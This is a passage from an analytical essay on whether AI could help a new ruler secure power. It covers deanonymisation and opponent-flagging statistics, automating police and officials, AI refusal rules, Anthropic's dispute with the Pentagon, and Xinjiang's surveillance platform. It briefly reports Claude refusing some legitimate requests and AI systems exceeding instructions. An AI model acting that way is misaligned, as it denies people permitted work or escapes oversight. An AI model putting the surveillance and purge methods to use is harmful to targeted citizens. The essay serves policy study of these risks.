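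All these tests favour the attacker to some degree. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had discussed their lives on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The best systems identified the person behind 47 to 48 percent of the interviews. When the six strongest systems gave confident answers, 89 to 97 percent were correct. But when Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. There was no answer key, so the true number may be higher, but ordinary people are much harder to find than people with a public presence.

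Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing a model had probably seen in training. One model failed to identify who wrote any of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. These methods therefore threaten a journalist with an anonymous blog, or an official who argues about policy under a pseudonym, far more than a bus driver who has never posted anything. Before police can arrest the person behind a Reddit username, someone still has to connect it to a name, perhaps by demanding records from Reddit.

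### Inferring what people think

A ruler who knows who wrote or signed something must still infer who would resist. Signing a petition is fairly direct evidence, but much of what governments hold is indirect. Turkey relied heavily on indirect evidence in its purge after part of the army tried and failed to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in July 2016. The government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, many of whom had used an encrypted messaging application called ByLock. Turkish intelligence had obtained data from ByLock's server, which the authorities used to produce lists of users. They also treated deposits at a bank linked to the movement, and membership of certain trade unions, as signs of loyalty to Gülen.

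The ByLock lists contained serious mistakes. In December 2017, seventeen months after the coup attempt, Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that 11,480 people had been wrongly linked to the application. They had installed other software, such as music players or programs showing the direction of prayer, that connected their phones to ByLock's server without their knowledge. Even correct entries were weak evidence of guilt. In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey in the case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher. It found that Turkish courts had treated use of ByLock as almost automatic proof of membership in an armed terrorist organisation, without establishing what the person knew or intended.

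Before AI, a government that wanted to identify opponents by more than crude signs needed people to read letters, listen to calls and write reports. A language model can read every message a state has obtained and summarise each person's opinions and friendships. This is probably the largest time saving in the whole process. It also partly overcomes preference falsification, because many people wrote quite openly before the seizure and a new ruler can search their old messages.

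The advantage fades as people change their minds or learn to be careful. An officer of the kind Singh describes, who sides with whoever he expects to win, may also be loyal today and disloyal once a rival seems stronger, so his past messages cannot show whether he will stay loyal. Researchers can measure how well models identify the author of a text because the answers can be checked, but nobody has a comparable measurement of how well they predict who will resist a new ruler.

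### Ranking millions of people

Even a very accurate system would flag mostly the wrong people if it searched a whole population for a small group. Suppose 50,000 of a country's 50 million adults actively oppose the new ruler, and a system detects 95 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 47,500 people and wrongly flag 499,500 of the other 49,950,000, so more than nine in ten people on the list would not be active opponents. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem because it results from how rare opponents are in the population.

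Lowering the rate of false alarms helps a great deal:

| False alarms among non-opponents | Opponents flagged | Others flagged | Share of the list who are opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47,500 | 499,500 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 47,500 | 49,950 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 47,500 | 4,995 | 90% |

A ruler could also rank people by how suspicious they look and act only on the top of the list, which would miss most opponents but produce fewer mistakes. Lermen and colleagues calculated this trade-off for matching online accounts. Even if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, their system could still find about 9 percent of the possible matches, and nine in ten of the matches it named would be correct. A search for opponents that worked equally well would find about 4,500 of the 50,000 opponents and wrongly name 500 other people. A real search would probably do worse, because disloyalty is much harder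 to detect than whether the same person wrote two accounts. Whether arresting those 4,500 made the ruler safer would depend on whether they included the organisers.

The system's flags would be more reliable if a ruler searched a small group where opponents are common. If 500 of 5,000 senior officers and officials were disloyal, the same system, with 95 percent detection and a 1 percent false alarm rate, would correctly flag 475 people and wrongly flag 45. More than nine in ten of the names would be right. Since insiders are the main threat, this is also where a new ruler most needs the information. But 95 percent detection would be very hard to achieve among insiders, because they know that others may be watching them and so write less down, and because they include the officers whose loyalty depends on what everyone else does.

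### Acting on the list

On 16 July 2016, the day after a coup attempt began in Turkey, the judicial authorities suspended about 2,700 judges and prosecutors. By 19 July the interior ministry had removed nearly 9,000 staff and the education ministry had suspended more than 15,000. Johannes Hahn, then a European commissioner, said the lists looked as though someone had prepared them beforehand. Over the next two years the government dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by emergency decree.

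Turkey did this without modern AI. When a government has already prepared its lists, searching faster saves little time after the seizure. AI would help more where opponents had never joined an organisation with a membership list or used an application that identified them, and where a new ruler had no list to start from. Turkey also moved quickly because its state still worked. Erdoğan had led the country since 2003, and ministries carried out his government's orders. Even with the same list, Burhan in Sudan might have lacked the organisation to use it.

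Moscow police used more automation. The city's metro introduced face recognition, in a system called Sfera, as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies*. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when no protest had begun. The software recognized known people in a crowd, but officers still made each arrest. In Xinjiang, too, police had to deal with the people the region's data platform flagged. With a list of 547,000 names, the total in the first row of the table, 10,000 officers would each have about 55 people to find, question and guard.

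A ruler can avoid much of this work by choosing a milder punishment. In Venezuela, managers only had to look someone up before hiring or promoting them. Signers became less likely to work in the public sector and more likely to do informal work with worse pay and less security. The state didn't need to arrest them, and punishing each additional signer cost it almost nothing.

### Whether a ruler would mind the errors

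Some rulers would accept wrongly identifying many people as opponents. They may believe that frightening half a million people is useful in itself, or that missing one conspirator is worse than ruining ten loyal officials. Turkey's government left most of the work of correcting mistakes to the people it had dismissed. It set up a commission to hear their appeals in 2017. By January 2023, with Erdoğan still in power, the commission had decided about 127,000 cases and found for the applicant in fewer than 18,000.

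Human reviewers may not catch the errors either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes investigative reports on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to recommend people as military targets. About 10 percent of its identifications were wrong, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was male. Staff who must review a long list quickly will tend to approve whatever the system suggests.

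But even a ruthless ruler has reasons to avoid errors, beyond the difficulty of replacing purged officials. Hsieh and colleagues estimate very roughly that Venezuela lost about 3 percent of its economic output because signers ended up in jobs that suited them less well. Errors also weaken the reason to obey, because people who see loyal neighbours punished may conclude that keeping quiet will not protect them.

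In the base-rate example, the ruler arrests 47,500 real opponents and harms 499,500 other people. If more than about 9.5 percent of those others became active opponents, the purge would increase opposition. This calculation leaves out relatives and friends, who could add to the opposition. It also leaves out fear and the possibility that the ruler keeps the wrongly named people in prison, either of which could reduce it. No study has measured what share of wrongly named people become active opponents after a purge of this kind. Still, a hasty search of the whole population appears much riskier for a new ruler than for an established one, who already has secure prisons and a reliable police force.

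This matters less when the punishment is mild, because a 5 percent pay cut will turn fewer people into conspirators than a night arrest. A ruler who understood this would probably search the elite closely, arrest only the people at the very top of the wider list, and use mild sanctions on the rest.

### Keeping less data, and destroying it

The surest protection is for the records not to exist. Data minimisation means collecting only what a service needs and deleting it once it is no longer needed. If Dutch municipalities had not recorded religion, the occupiers would have had much less information for checking who had obeyed their registration order. Google announced in December 2023 that it would move people's location histories from its own servers to their phones, so it would no longer hold the central store that police had searched in the Chatrie case.

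Minimisation can be harmful, because governments often collect data for good reasons. Afghanistan's payroll system helped to stop theft, and welfare offices need to know who is poor. A less drastic option is to keep the necessary records in separate databases, so that a ruler has to obtain and link them one at a time. This offers less protection than it used to, because AI has made linking easier. Minimisation also doesn't stop a ruler from collecting new data. Most Dutch Jews obeyed the January 1941 order to register, before anyone could know where it would lead, and Afghan soldiers came forward to register with the Taliban.

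Destroying records in an emergency is much harder than never collecting them. In March 1943 a Dutch resistance group blew up part of Amsterdam's population registry and set fire to the files, destroying about 15 percent of them. The Germans executed twelve of the people involved. Officials could still catch forged identity cards by checking them against duplicate records in The Hague, so in April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building that held the duplicates, at the resistance's request. The raid killed about 60 people and came when the deportations from the Netherlands were almost complete.

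Digital records are easier to erase than paper ones, but also easier to copy. Tascón and Venezuela's electoral authority took the lists off their websites after the recall vote, as the Maisanta program was spreading through government offices. Officials planning to delete such records would have to erase all backups and contractors' copies, and begin while they still had the authority to order it. In an executive coup, they may get no clear signal to start, and the person who could give the order may be the one seizing power.

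Individuals can do even less to protect themselves. Removing names from a text gives little protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that AI systems had been able to identify, and at least one system still identified 85 percent of the interviews. Replacing revealing details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy by half. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI system rewrite a text helps only partly, because the author's ideas and knowledge remain in it. Deleting old posts does not remove them from models that have already trained on them, so people who wrote openly for years under a good government cannot take back what they wrote when a bad one comes to power.

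## Replacing officials, police and soldiers with AI systems

A new ruler with a list of opponents still needs people to act on it. Clerks have to cancel passports, police have to make arrests, and soldiers may have to back up the police if a crowd gathers. Replacing these people with AI would help the ruler more than any search of records, but it would take much more advanced technology.

### How subordinates hold a ruler back

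Subordinates can refuse an order outright. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor that evening, but the resignations caused an outcry, and Nixon left office within ten months.

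People who are afraid to refuse orders can still work slowly or leak plans. In September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German official in occupied Copenhagen, warned Danish politicians that a round-up of the country's Jews was days away, and more than 7,000 people escaped to Sweden. Subordinates can also change sides. When the Philippine defence minister and a senior general broke with President Ferdinand Marcos in February 1986, crowds came out to protect them, more military units joined them, and Marcos fled three days later.

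These possibilities constrain a ruler even when nobody disobeys. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, notes that rulers facing a protest don't know whether their troops will fire on the protesters or rebel, so they hesitate to give the order. For example, South Korean soldiers were reluctant to enforce martial law in December 2024. Davidson told Filan that leaders who depend on people also need an ideology or an excuse that supporters can rally behind, which limits how openly they can grab power.

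AI systems with singular loyalty would obey the ruler without any of this. They would not warn a friend or stall over paperwork. The ruler would also avoid the coordination problem that Naunihal Singh describes, because the systems would follow orders regardless of what they expected the others to do.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest, and a court allows the automation to go ahead. The president can then replace those officials with AI systems, whereas Nixon needed a willing person to replace Attorney General Elliot Richardson in 1973.

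### The security-apparatus argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two restraints on a government, refusal and overthrow. Both work because the people in the police, intelligence services and army come from the population. A government that badly mistreats the groups its officers come from risks losing those officers.

AI systems have no relatives in the crowd and can be built without any discretion. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments would want to automate even if they weren't planning repression, because AI officials, if successfully controlled, would not build independent power bases, take bribes or challenge their superiors out of conviction. That control isn't guaranteed, since AI systems sometimes exceed their instructions.

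A ruler could benefit long before automation was complete. Suppose AI let a force of 150,000 police shrink to 15,000. Finding 15,000 loyal people is much easier than finding 150,000. The ruler could recruit them all from one region or clan, as Saddam Hussein did for his most important posts, and pay each officer ten times as much from the same wage budget. But the ruler would also depend more on each person who remained, and a few hundred technicians who refused to service the machines might stop the whole force.

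Replacing officials, police and soldiers with AI systems would help a new ruler secure power sooner only if the replacement were quick, and its speed would differ a great deal between office work and work on the streets.

### Clerical and legal work

AI could take over clerical work first, since that work doesn't require a body. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

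Much of the work in a passport or tax office takes a trained person minutes or hours, so reliability is probably now a bigger obstacle than task length. An office cannot run on a system that fails half the time, and the tasks that AI systems complete 80 percent of the time are considerably shorter. METR's tasks also come mostly from software work and have clear instructions and a definite right answer, whereas an official with a contradictory file may have to telephone three people to find out what happened.

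Governments have nonetheless automated clerical decisions with far cruder tools. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent demands for repayment, with little of the checking that staff had done before. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The method was unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Automation removed the officials who might have caught the errors, and it took outsiders and the courts more than three years to stop the scheme.

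The US defence department has given frontier models more sensitive work. Citing the court record in the department's dispute with Anthropic, PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the department asked Anthropic's model Claude to help with threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages. Analysts who do this work are among the people a new ruler would most want to stop depending on.

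The supply of AI workers may not be a constraint for long. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a leading AI company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert. Because each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, they could do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. The estimate depends on demanding assumptions about efficiency, but even a thousandth of the lower figure would be equivalent to 5 million workers, more than twice the civilian workforce of the US federal government.

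AI workers could also replace some of the experience lost in a purge like Turkey's. A system that had read an office's files would immediately have some of the dismissed officials' knowledge, but not the parts nobody wrote down, such as which supplier always delivers late.

AI could draft decrees, indictments and replies to court challenges in bulk. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they barely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a ruler could investigate every opponent's taxes and building permits while leaving supporters alone. But a person still has to sign the indictment and a judge has to accept it, which is a serious obstacle for the leader of a military coup, though less so for a president who has spent years appointing judges.

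### Supervising the staff who remain

A ruler who cannot yet replace officials could use AI to watch them. Officials can resist orders by working slowly, because superiors can rarely tell deliberate delay from overwork. An AI system that tracked every file could compare each official's pace with that of colleagues and identify who opened a document shortly before it leaked.

A rough calculation suggests that this would be affordable. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that a person takes in or produces about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, or 18,000 an hour. Processing that many with OpenAI's most expensive model would have cost about $1 at the start of 2025. Reading everything that 500,000 officials read and wrote during an eight-hour day would therefore have cost about $4 million, or $1 billion over 250 working days. Todd expects such costs to fall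 about threefold each year, which would reduce the annual cost to roughly $110 million after two years.

Close supervision would make it more dangerous for officials to leak or stall. It needs no robots, so a new ruler could introduce it within the first months in offices that already work on computers. But officials would adapt, for example by meeting in person or following to the letter any rules that slow things down. Supervision also does little about officers who are waiting to see who wins, since they have nothing to hide until they choose a side.

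### Policing

Software can identify a person and draft the arrest warrant, but somebody still has to climb the stairs, restrain the person, drive them to the station and guard the cell. A ruler can avoid some of this physical work by punishing people through their jobs, as Venezuela's government did, or through their bank accounts. To do the rest, machines would need roughly the abilities of a human officer.

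Todd wrote in January 2025 that robots barely had the dexterity of a toddler, and asked what would happen if that changed. At the time, a humanoid robot cost about $100,000, or about $3.80 an hour if it ran day and night for three years. Maintenance would roughly double that, electricity would add 3 cents, and the AI to run it might cost up to $10. The total is up to about $18 an hour, the figure Forethought quotes.

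| Price of the robot | Purchase, per hour | Maintenance, per hour | Electricity, per hour | AI, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (early 2025) | $3.80 | $3.80 | $0.03 | up to $10 | about $18 |
| $10,000 (output up a thousandfold) | $0.38 | $0.38 | $0.03 | negligible | about $0.80 |
| $2,000 (cheaper still, with fewer materials than a car) | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.03 | negligible | about $0.19 |

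The lower rows assume that costs fall by about a fifth each time production doubles, as they did for solar power, and that AI becomes much cheaper to run. Other estimates are less optimistic. The investment bank William Blair expects robots to cost $20,000 to $30,000 each, with running costs below $10 an hour, by the early 2030s. The Robot Report cites a leading developer whose robots cost several hundred thousand dollars each. At $300,000 per robot, Todd's method gives about $23 an hour, excluding the cost of running the AI.

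Cost probably matters less to a ruler than to a factory owner, who buys a robot if it is cheaper than a worker. An insecure ruler might pay more for a guard that cannot change sides. A robot working around the clock could cover the shifts of about four officers, so about 37,500 robots could replace a force of 150,000. At $18 an hour each, they would cost about $6 billion a year, which a large country could afford.

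The number of robots is a tighter limit. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. The table shows when a ruler would have enough robots to replace the 150,000 officers, on the generous assumptions that these robots could do police work and that output doubled every year after 2025.

| Share of world output the ruler obtains | One robot for each officer | One robot for every four officers |
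|---|---|---|
| All of it | in the fourth year | in the second year |
| A tenth | in the seventh year | in the fifth year |

A ruler who controlled a large car industry might be able to build enough robots sooner. Todd estimates that converted car factories could build about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years, if half of the material capacity now used for cars could go into robots. On the same assumptions, replacing the whole police force, even at one robot per officer, would use the capacity needed for about 16,000 cars, which one large plant builds in a month. A more sceptical contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots. But that many robots could replace much of the world's manual labour, and replacing one country's police would take less than a thousandth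 as many.

Getting a robot that works at all is harder. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* says full-scale deployment is years away and manufacturers first have to make robots safe to work among people, keep them running, improve their dexterity and mobility, and cut their cost radically. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, many industrial customers expect 99.99 percent reliability, which the manufacturer Agility has achieved in some applications but not in general-purpose work.

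A ruler might accept less reliable robots than a business would. One stalled robot can halt a production line, but if 1 percent of a robot police force broke down, the other 99 percent could carry on. A ruler may also not care much whether the machines injure bystanders. Commercial forecasts may therefore somewhat overstate how long a ruler would have to wait. But this would not help someone who seized power today, because current humanoid robots cannot search a block of flats even when they work properly. If consolidation takes about two years, robots could replace the police in that time only if capable models were already in production when power was seized.

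### Armed force

There are far more machines that can kill people than machines that can arrest them. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small first-person-view drones that year, up from more than 1.5 million in 2024. Vladimir Putin said Russia produced more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. A ruler could get tens of thousands of armed drones far sooner than the same number of robot police officers.

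Most of these drones still need a human pilot, who can refuse orders. Full autonomy would remove the pilot, but people would still have to charge the batteries, load the explosives and repair the radio links. But a drone crew can be small and sit far from the crowd, so the ruler has fewer people to worry about. Armed force may therefore depend less on human loyalty than policing does, well before anyone builds a robot that can do a police officer's job well.

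But drones armed for war would be a poor tool for most of what a new ruler has to do. Davidson told Filan that a president with a loyal robot army would probably avoid showing more force than necessary, because looking legitimate would still be useful. The president would use the machines to send protesters home, then ignore courts and legislators more openly as it became clear nobody could stop him. To clear protests this way, the machines would have to push, block and detain people. A ruler who could only bomb a crowd or leave it alone would face the same choice as rulers with unreliable troops, and a massacre might bring more people onto the streets.

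### Building AI that refuses

Developers could choose not to make AI systems loyal to a single person. Davidson argues in his 80,000 Hours interview that an AI army could resist coups better than a human one. American soldiers are strongly committed to democracy, but some might support a coup if the government seemed corrupt and failing. Designers could in principle build an AI without the ordinary weaknesses of human psychology and test it in a very wide range of situations. It might be loyal above all to a constitution, or to the combined wishes of a large group of people, with a way for a large majority to change the rules.

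Wiblin raises the military objection that commanders will not want weapons that pause to assess legality during a battle. Davidson answers that human soldiers already fight effectively and would still refuse to join a coup, so it should be possible to build AI that does both. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then act against a rebellion, which would preserve the human check where a new ruler would most want to remove it.

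Some developers have already published rules of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic itself asks. The reasoning closely follows the security-apparatus argument. Past seizures of power needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to serve as a similar check. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life.

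These rules allow a model fewer ways to resist than a person has. A soldier can refuse, leak the plan or join the other side, whereas Anthropic wants a model that is given an order it objects to to say so and stop helping. Claude's constitution forbids sabotage and, for now, rules out unauthorised whistleblowing. There are good reasons for these limits, since a model that changed sides whenever it judged its masters illegitimate would be dangerous in other ways. But stopping work may not be enough to prevent a coup. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed with a tenth of military AI systems loyal to the plotter if the other 90 percent did nothing.

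A model also has to identify whose orders to refuse. After a military coup this may be fairly clear, if the model receives accurate news. In an executive coup, a ruler changes the law step by step, and an AI system trained to obey the law would obey the new one. Forethought considers letting a court or committee settle unclear cases, but a system that always deferred to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. Davidson suggests to Filan that AI could predict what the Supreme Court would decide if the judges were acting in good faith. Filan worries that AI could enforce the law too strictly. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, which machines that enforced every law perfectly would have prevented. Davidson concedes that even a careful version of law-following AI might lock in too much.

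### Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought publicly over limits of this kind. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without people, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatened privacy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "all lawful uses". In February, President Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

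Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws, and the results so far conflict:

- **San Francisco, August 2026.** Judge Rita Lin found the designation unlawful. The law in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems.
- **Washington, 25 September 2026.** A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, whatever their motive.

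Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised national security work. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly, PJ Media reports. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. At the end of September the company was considering a further appeal.

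The department also had a practical complaint, because Claude had refused some legitimate requests, such as ones involving intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic responded by building Claude Gov, a version that could do more national security work, while keeping its two restrictions. So the developer can loosen a model's refusals when a customer has a good reason to ask, and presumably could even if the reason were bad.

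The dispute shows that someone consolidating power could get around a reluctant developer fairly easily by buying from another one. If the appeals court's reading stands, a US administration can treat built-in refusals as grounds for excluding a supplier from military work, and the remaining suppliers will tend to be those whose models refuse less. "All lawful uses" also protects people only as well as the law does, and a ruler carrying out an executive coup is rewriting the law. Anthropic's refusal did keep the disagreement public for more than seven months, though, which gave courts and newspapers time to examine what the government wanted.

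### When the ruler controls the developer

A ruler might control the developer too, by nationalising it, threatening its executives or having run it all along. Contracts would then offer no protection, since the ruler would control both parties. Davidson told Filan that even without such control, a few competing companies would be in a weak position if the executive branch demanded models without safeguards.

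Refusals built into the model would last longer, but probably not by much. As Davidson understands it, staff at leading companies already have fairly easy access to "helpful-only" versions, which follow nearly any instruction. A ruler who took over such a company might not need to retrain the model. If retraining were necessary, Claude would not be supposed to resist it, even if Anthropic's normal chain of authority were compromised. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should withdraw its help in that case, but should not deceive anyone or copy itself elsewhere. The constitution applies only to Anthropic's general models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it.

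Securing power would be harder for a ruler who controlled only one of several AI developers. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. This arrangement would have to be in place before the seizure, and somebody would have to stop the new ruler from dismantling it afterwards. A plotter could also get around it by retraining a model that anyone can download, though such models may be less capable than the best ones.

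Engineers could still hold such a ruler back. They would have to find the unrestricted version, adapt it for police or military use and keep it running, and they could refuse, delay, leak or leave. There are far fewer of them than there are police officers, so a ruler would find them easier to bribe or threaten, but also much harder to replace quickly. Their leverage may not last, because Davidson expects AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over.

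## How fast mass surveillance can be built: Xinjiang as a benchmark

A new ruler who can find opponents and get orders carried out still has to watch everyone else. Starting in August 2016, China very quickly built a mass surveillance system in Xinjiang, a north-western region of 23 million people, and left enough records for outsiders to date the steps. Nearly half the residents are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Officials described the campaign as counter-terrorism. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the campaign put up to a million people in "political education" camps.

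### A year of building

Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary, its most powerful official, in August 2016. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold tracked his hiring from abroad through the regional authorities' online job advertisements. Their China Brief article *Chen Quanguo* (2017) counts 90,866 security jobs advertised by July 2017. 95 percent were for assistant police, contract workers who usually needed only a middle or high school education. Most were to staff an estimated 7,500 "convenience police stations", street-corner posts for watching the neighbourhood that also lend umbrellas and charge phones. In dense city centres, the stations are 300 to 500 metres apart.

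The table adds dates from the pair's earlier article, *Xinjiang’s Rapidly Evolving Security State* (2017), from Zenz's testimony to the US Congress, *China’s Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (2018), and from Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Chen arrives. Police begin posting procurement notices for a new data platform. |
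| September 2016 | Chen tells officials to place "stability above all else". |
| October 2016 | State media praise the first convenience police stations. The authorities start requiring officials to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes. |
| December 2016 | The year's advertised security posts reach 31,687, more than three times the total for 2015. |
| January 2017 | Hotan prefecture alone has 1,130 stations, with six officers each. |
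| February 2017 | Xinjiang has advertised almost 10,000 more posts in two months. Chen asks the new police to respond to trouble in under a minute. |
| March 2017 | The region has built or renovated about 7,300 stations. |
| June 2017 | The data platform sends out more than 24,000 names in one week in the south. |
| July 2017 | Posts advertised since Chen's arrival reach 90,866. |

Chen had nearly all his stations within about seven months, but he was still recruiting staff for them. The totals for 2016 and early 2017 imply that Xinjiang advertised at least half of the posts between March and July. Many then stayed empty. In the samples that Zenz and Leibold checked, the authorities filled 86 percent of assistant police posts in 2016 but only 63 percent in 2017, and some station recruitment drives that year filled about 40 percent of their posts. Zenz later raised the first-year count of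 advertised posts to 100,680 and lowered the share of them that were for assistant police to 86 percent, so the figures are probably accurate to within about 10 percent.

### Tibet, and the years since 2009

Chen had done this before in the Tibet Autonomous Region, which he ran from August 2011. He introduced the same kind of station there within two months. Lhasa, the capital, had 161 of them a year later, and the region had more than 700 by 2016. According to the International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, the authorities also began dividing urban neighbourhoods into small units in April 2012, with a committee in each neighbourhood to record information about residents. The Party sent more than 20,000 members and officials to live in villages and townships, and another 7,000 to monasteries.

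Zenz and Leibold say that Chen accomplished in one year in Xinjiang what had taken him five in Tibet. Their hiring figures support this. Tibet advertised about 400 policing posts per 100,000 residents over his five years there, and Xinjiang advertised 394 in one year. He must have been faster partly because he already had a tested design. Other rulers could copy that design or buy much of the equipment. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang 2025, Associated Press) reports that China now sells surveillance technology to countries such as Iran and Russia.

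Xinjiang also had a head start, because Chen's first year was the last and fastest stage of an eight-year project. Riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed hundreds of people in July 2009, by Kang's account. Three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time told him that officials blamed the police for failing to identify dangerous people in advance. Xinjiang's police databases were unconnected, so the region set out to merge them with records from banks, railways and phone companies. Between 2006 and the summer of 2016 it advertised 64,505 security posts, nearly two fifths of the total it had advertised by the end of Chen's first year. By 2016 Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras, and since 2014 the region had sent 200,000 officials and state employees on regular visits to people's homes.

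### How the data platform worked

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, is the police data system that flags people in Xinjiang for investigation. In March 2016, five months before Chen arrived, a state-owned military contractor announced that it had won a contract to build such a system. Human Rights Watch later obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used with the IJOP and hired a German security company to reverse engineer it.

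The platform received data from cameras, some with facial recognition, and from devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It also received records of who passed through checkpoints and the gates of housing estates. Other data came from electricity meters, petrol stations, parcel deliveries, and banking, health and family planning records. The platform linked all this using each person's national identity card number. Officials collected further details during home visits, including residents' blood type and height in centimetres.

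It then flagged departures from what its designers considered normal:

- using a phone or car registered to somebody else
- using an unusual amount of electricity
- leaving one's registered area without permission, or staying abroad "too long"
- letting a phone, identity card or vehicle drop out of the system's sight
- being related to someone who had just got a new phone number

Leaked bulletins from the Party command running the crackdown show how the authorities used such searches. *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), issued five days later, lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed accounts three or more times using the same identity card.

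When the platform flagged someone, police, local officials and village visiting teams were supposed to act the same day, often by going to the person's home. The app provided questions to ask. An official investigating high electricity use, for instance, could record that the household had bought new appliances, was renovating, farmed or had no explanation. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), officials weighed the flag against other information, including the person's "general performance", before sending anyone to a camp. The app also logged officers' locations when they submitted reports and scored their work. AI could make similar supervision of staff cheaper elsewhere.

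Very little of this surveillance needed advanced AI. Most of what Human Rights Watch could reconstruct followed simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate". The organisation could not see inside the central system, which may have used more sophisticated methods. Still, crude rules were enough to flag people for a campaign of mass detention, because the state had the staff to follow up and tolerated mistakes.

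### One week in June 2017

*"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in Xinjiang's four southern prefectures from 19 to 25 June 2017. Roughly ten million people lived there, so this was about one resident in 400.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
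| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them on criminal charges | 706 | 3% |

The rows leave about 400 people unaccounted for. The figures also come from one week at the height of the crackdown, so they don't give a normal rate.

Officials had dealt with most of a very long list within days, because Xinjiang already had police stations every few hundred metres and places to hold detainees. According to the bulletin, many others were out of reach because they had moved away or used phones registered to someone else, or because the names belonged to dead people whose documents were still in use. Better record matching could have helped with those cases, but it would have helped less with another complaint, that local staff found public officials and university students "difficult to handle".

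### Which of the work AI could do

Xinjiang's software took about 15 months from the announcement of the contract to the bulletins of June 2017, after seven years of work on merging databases. Today a small team using AI could write rules like the platform's in days. Connecting the data sources would still take longer, because it also requires installing equipment. For example, the region had to equip every petrol station to read number plates and identity cards.

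AI would have made little difference to construction. Xinjiang built or renovated about 35 stations a day, which took money, builders and sites.

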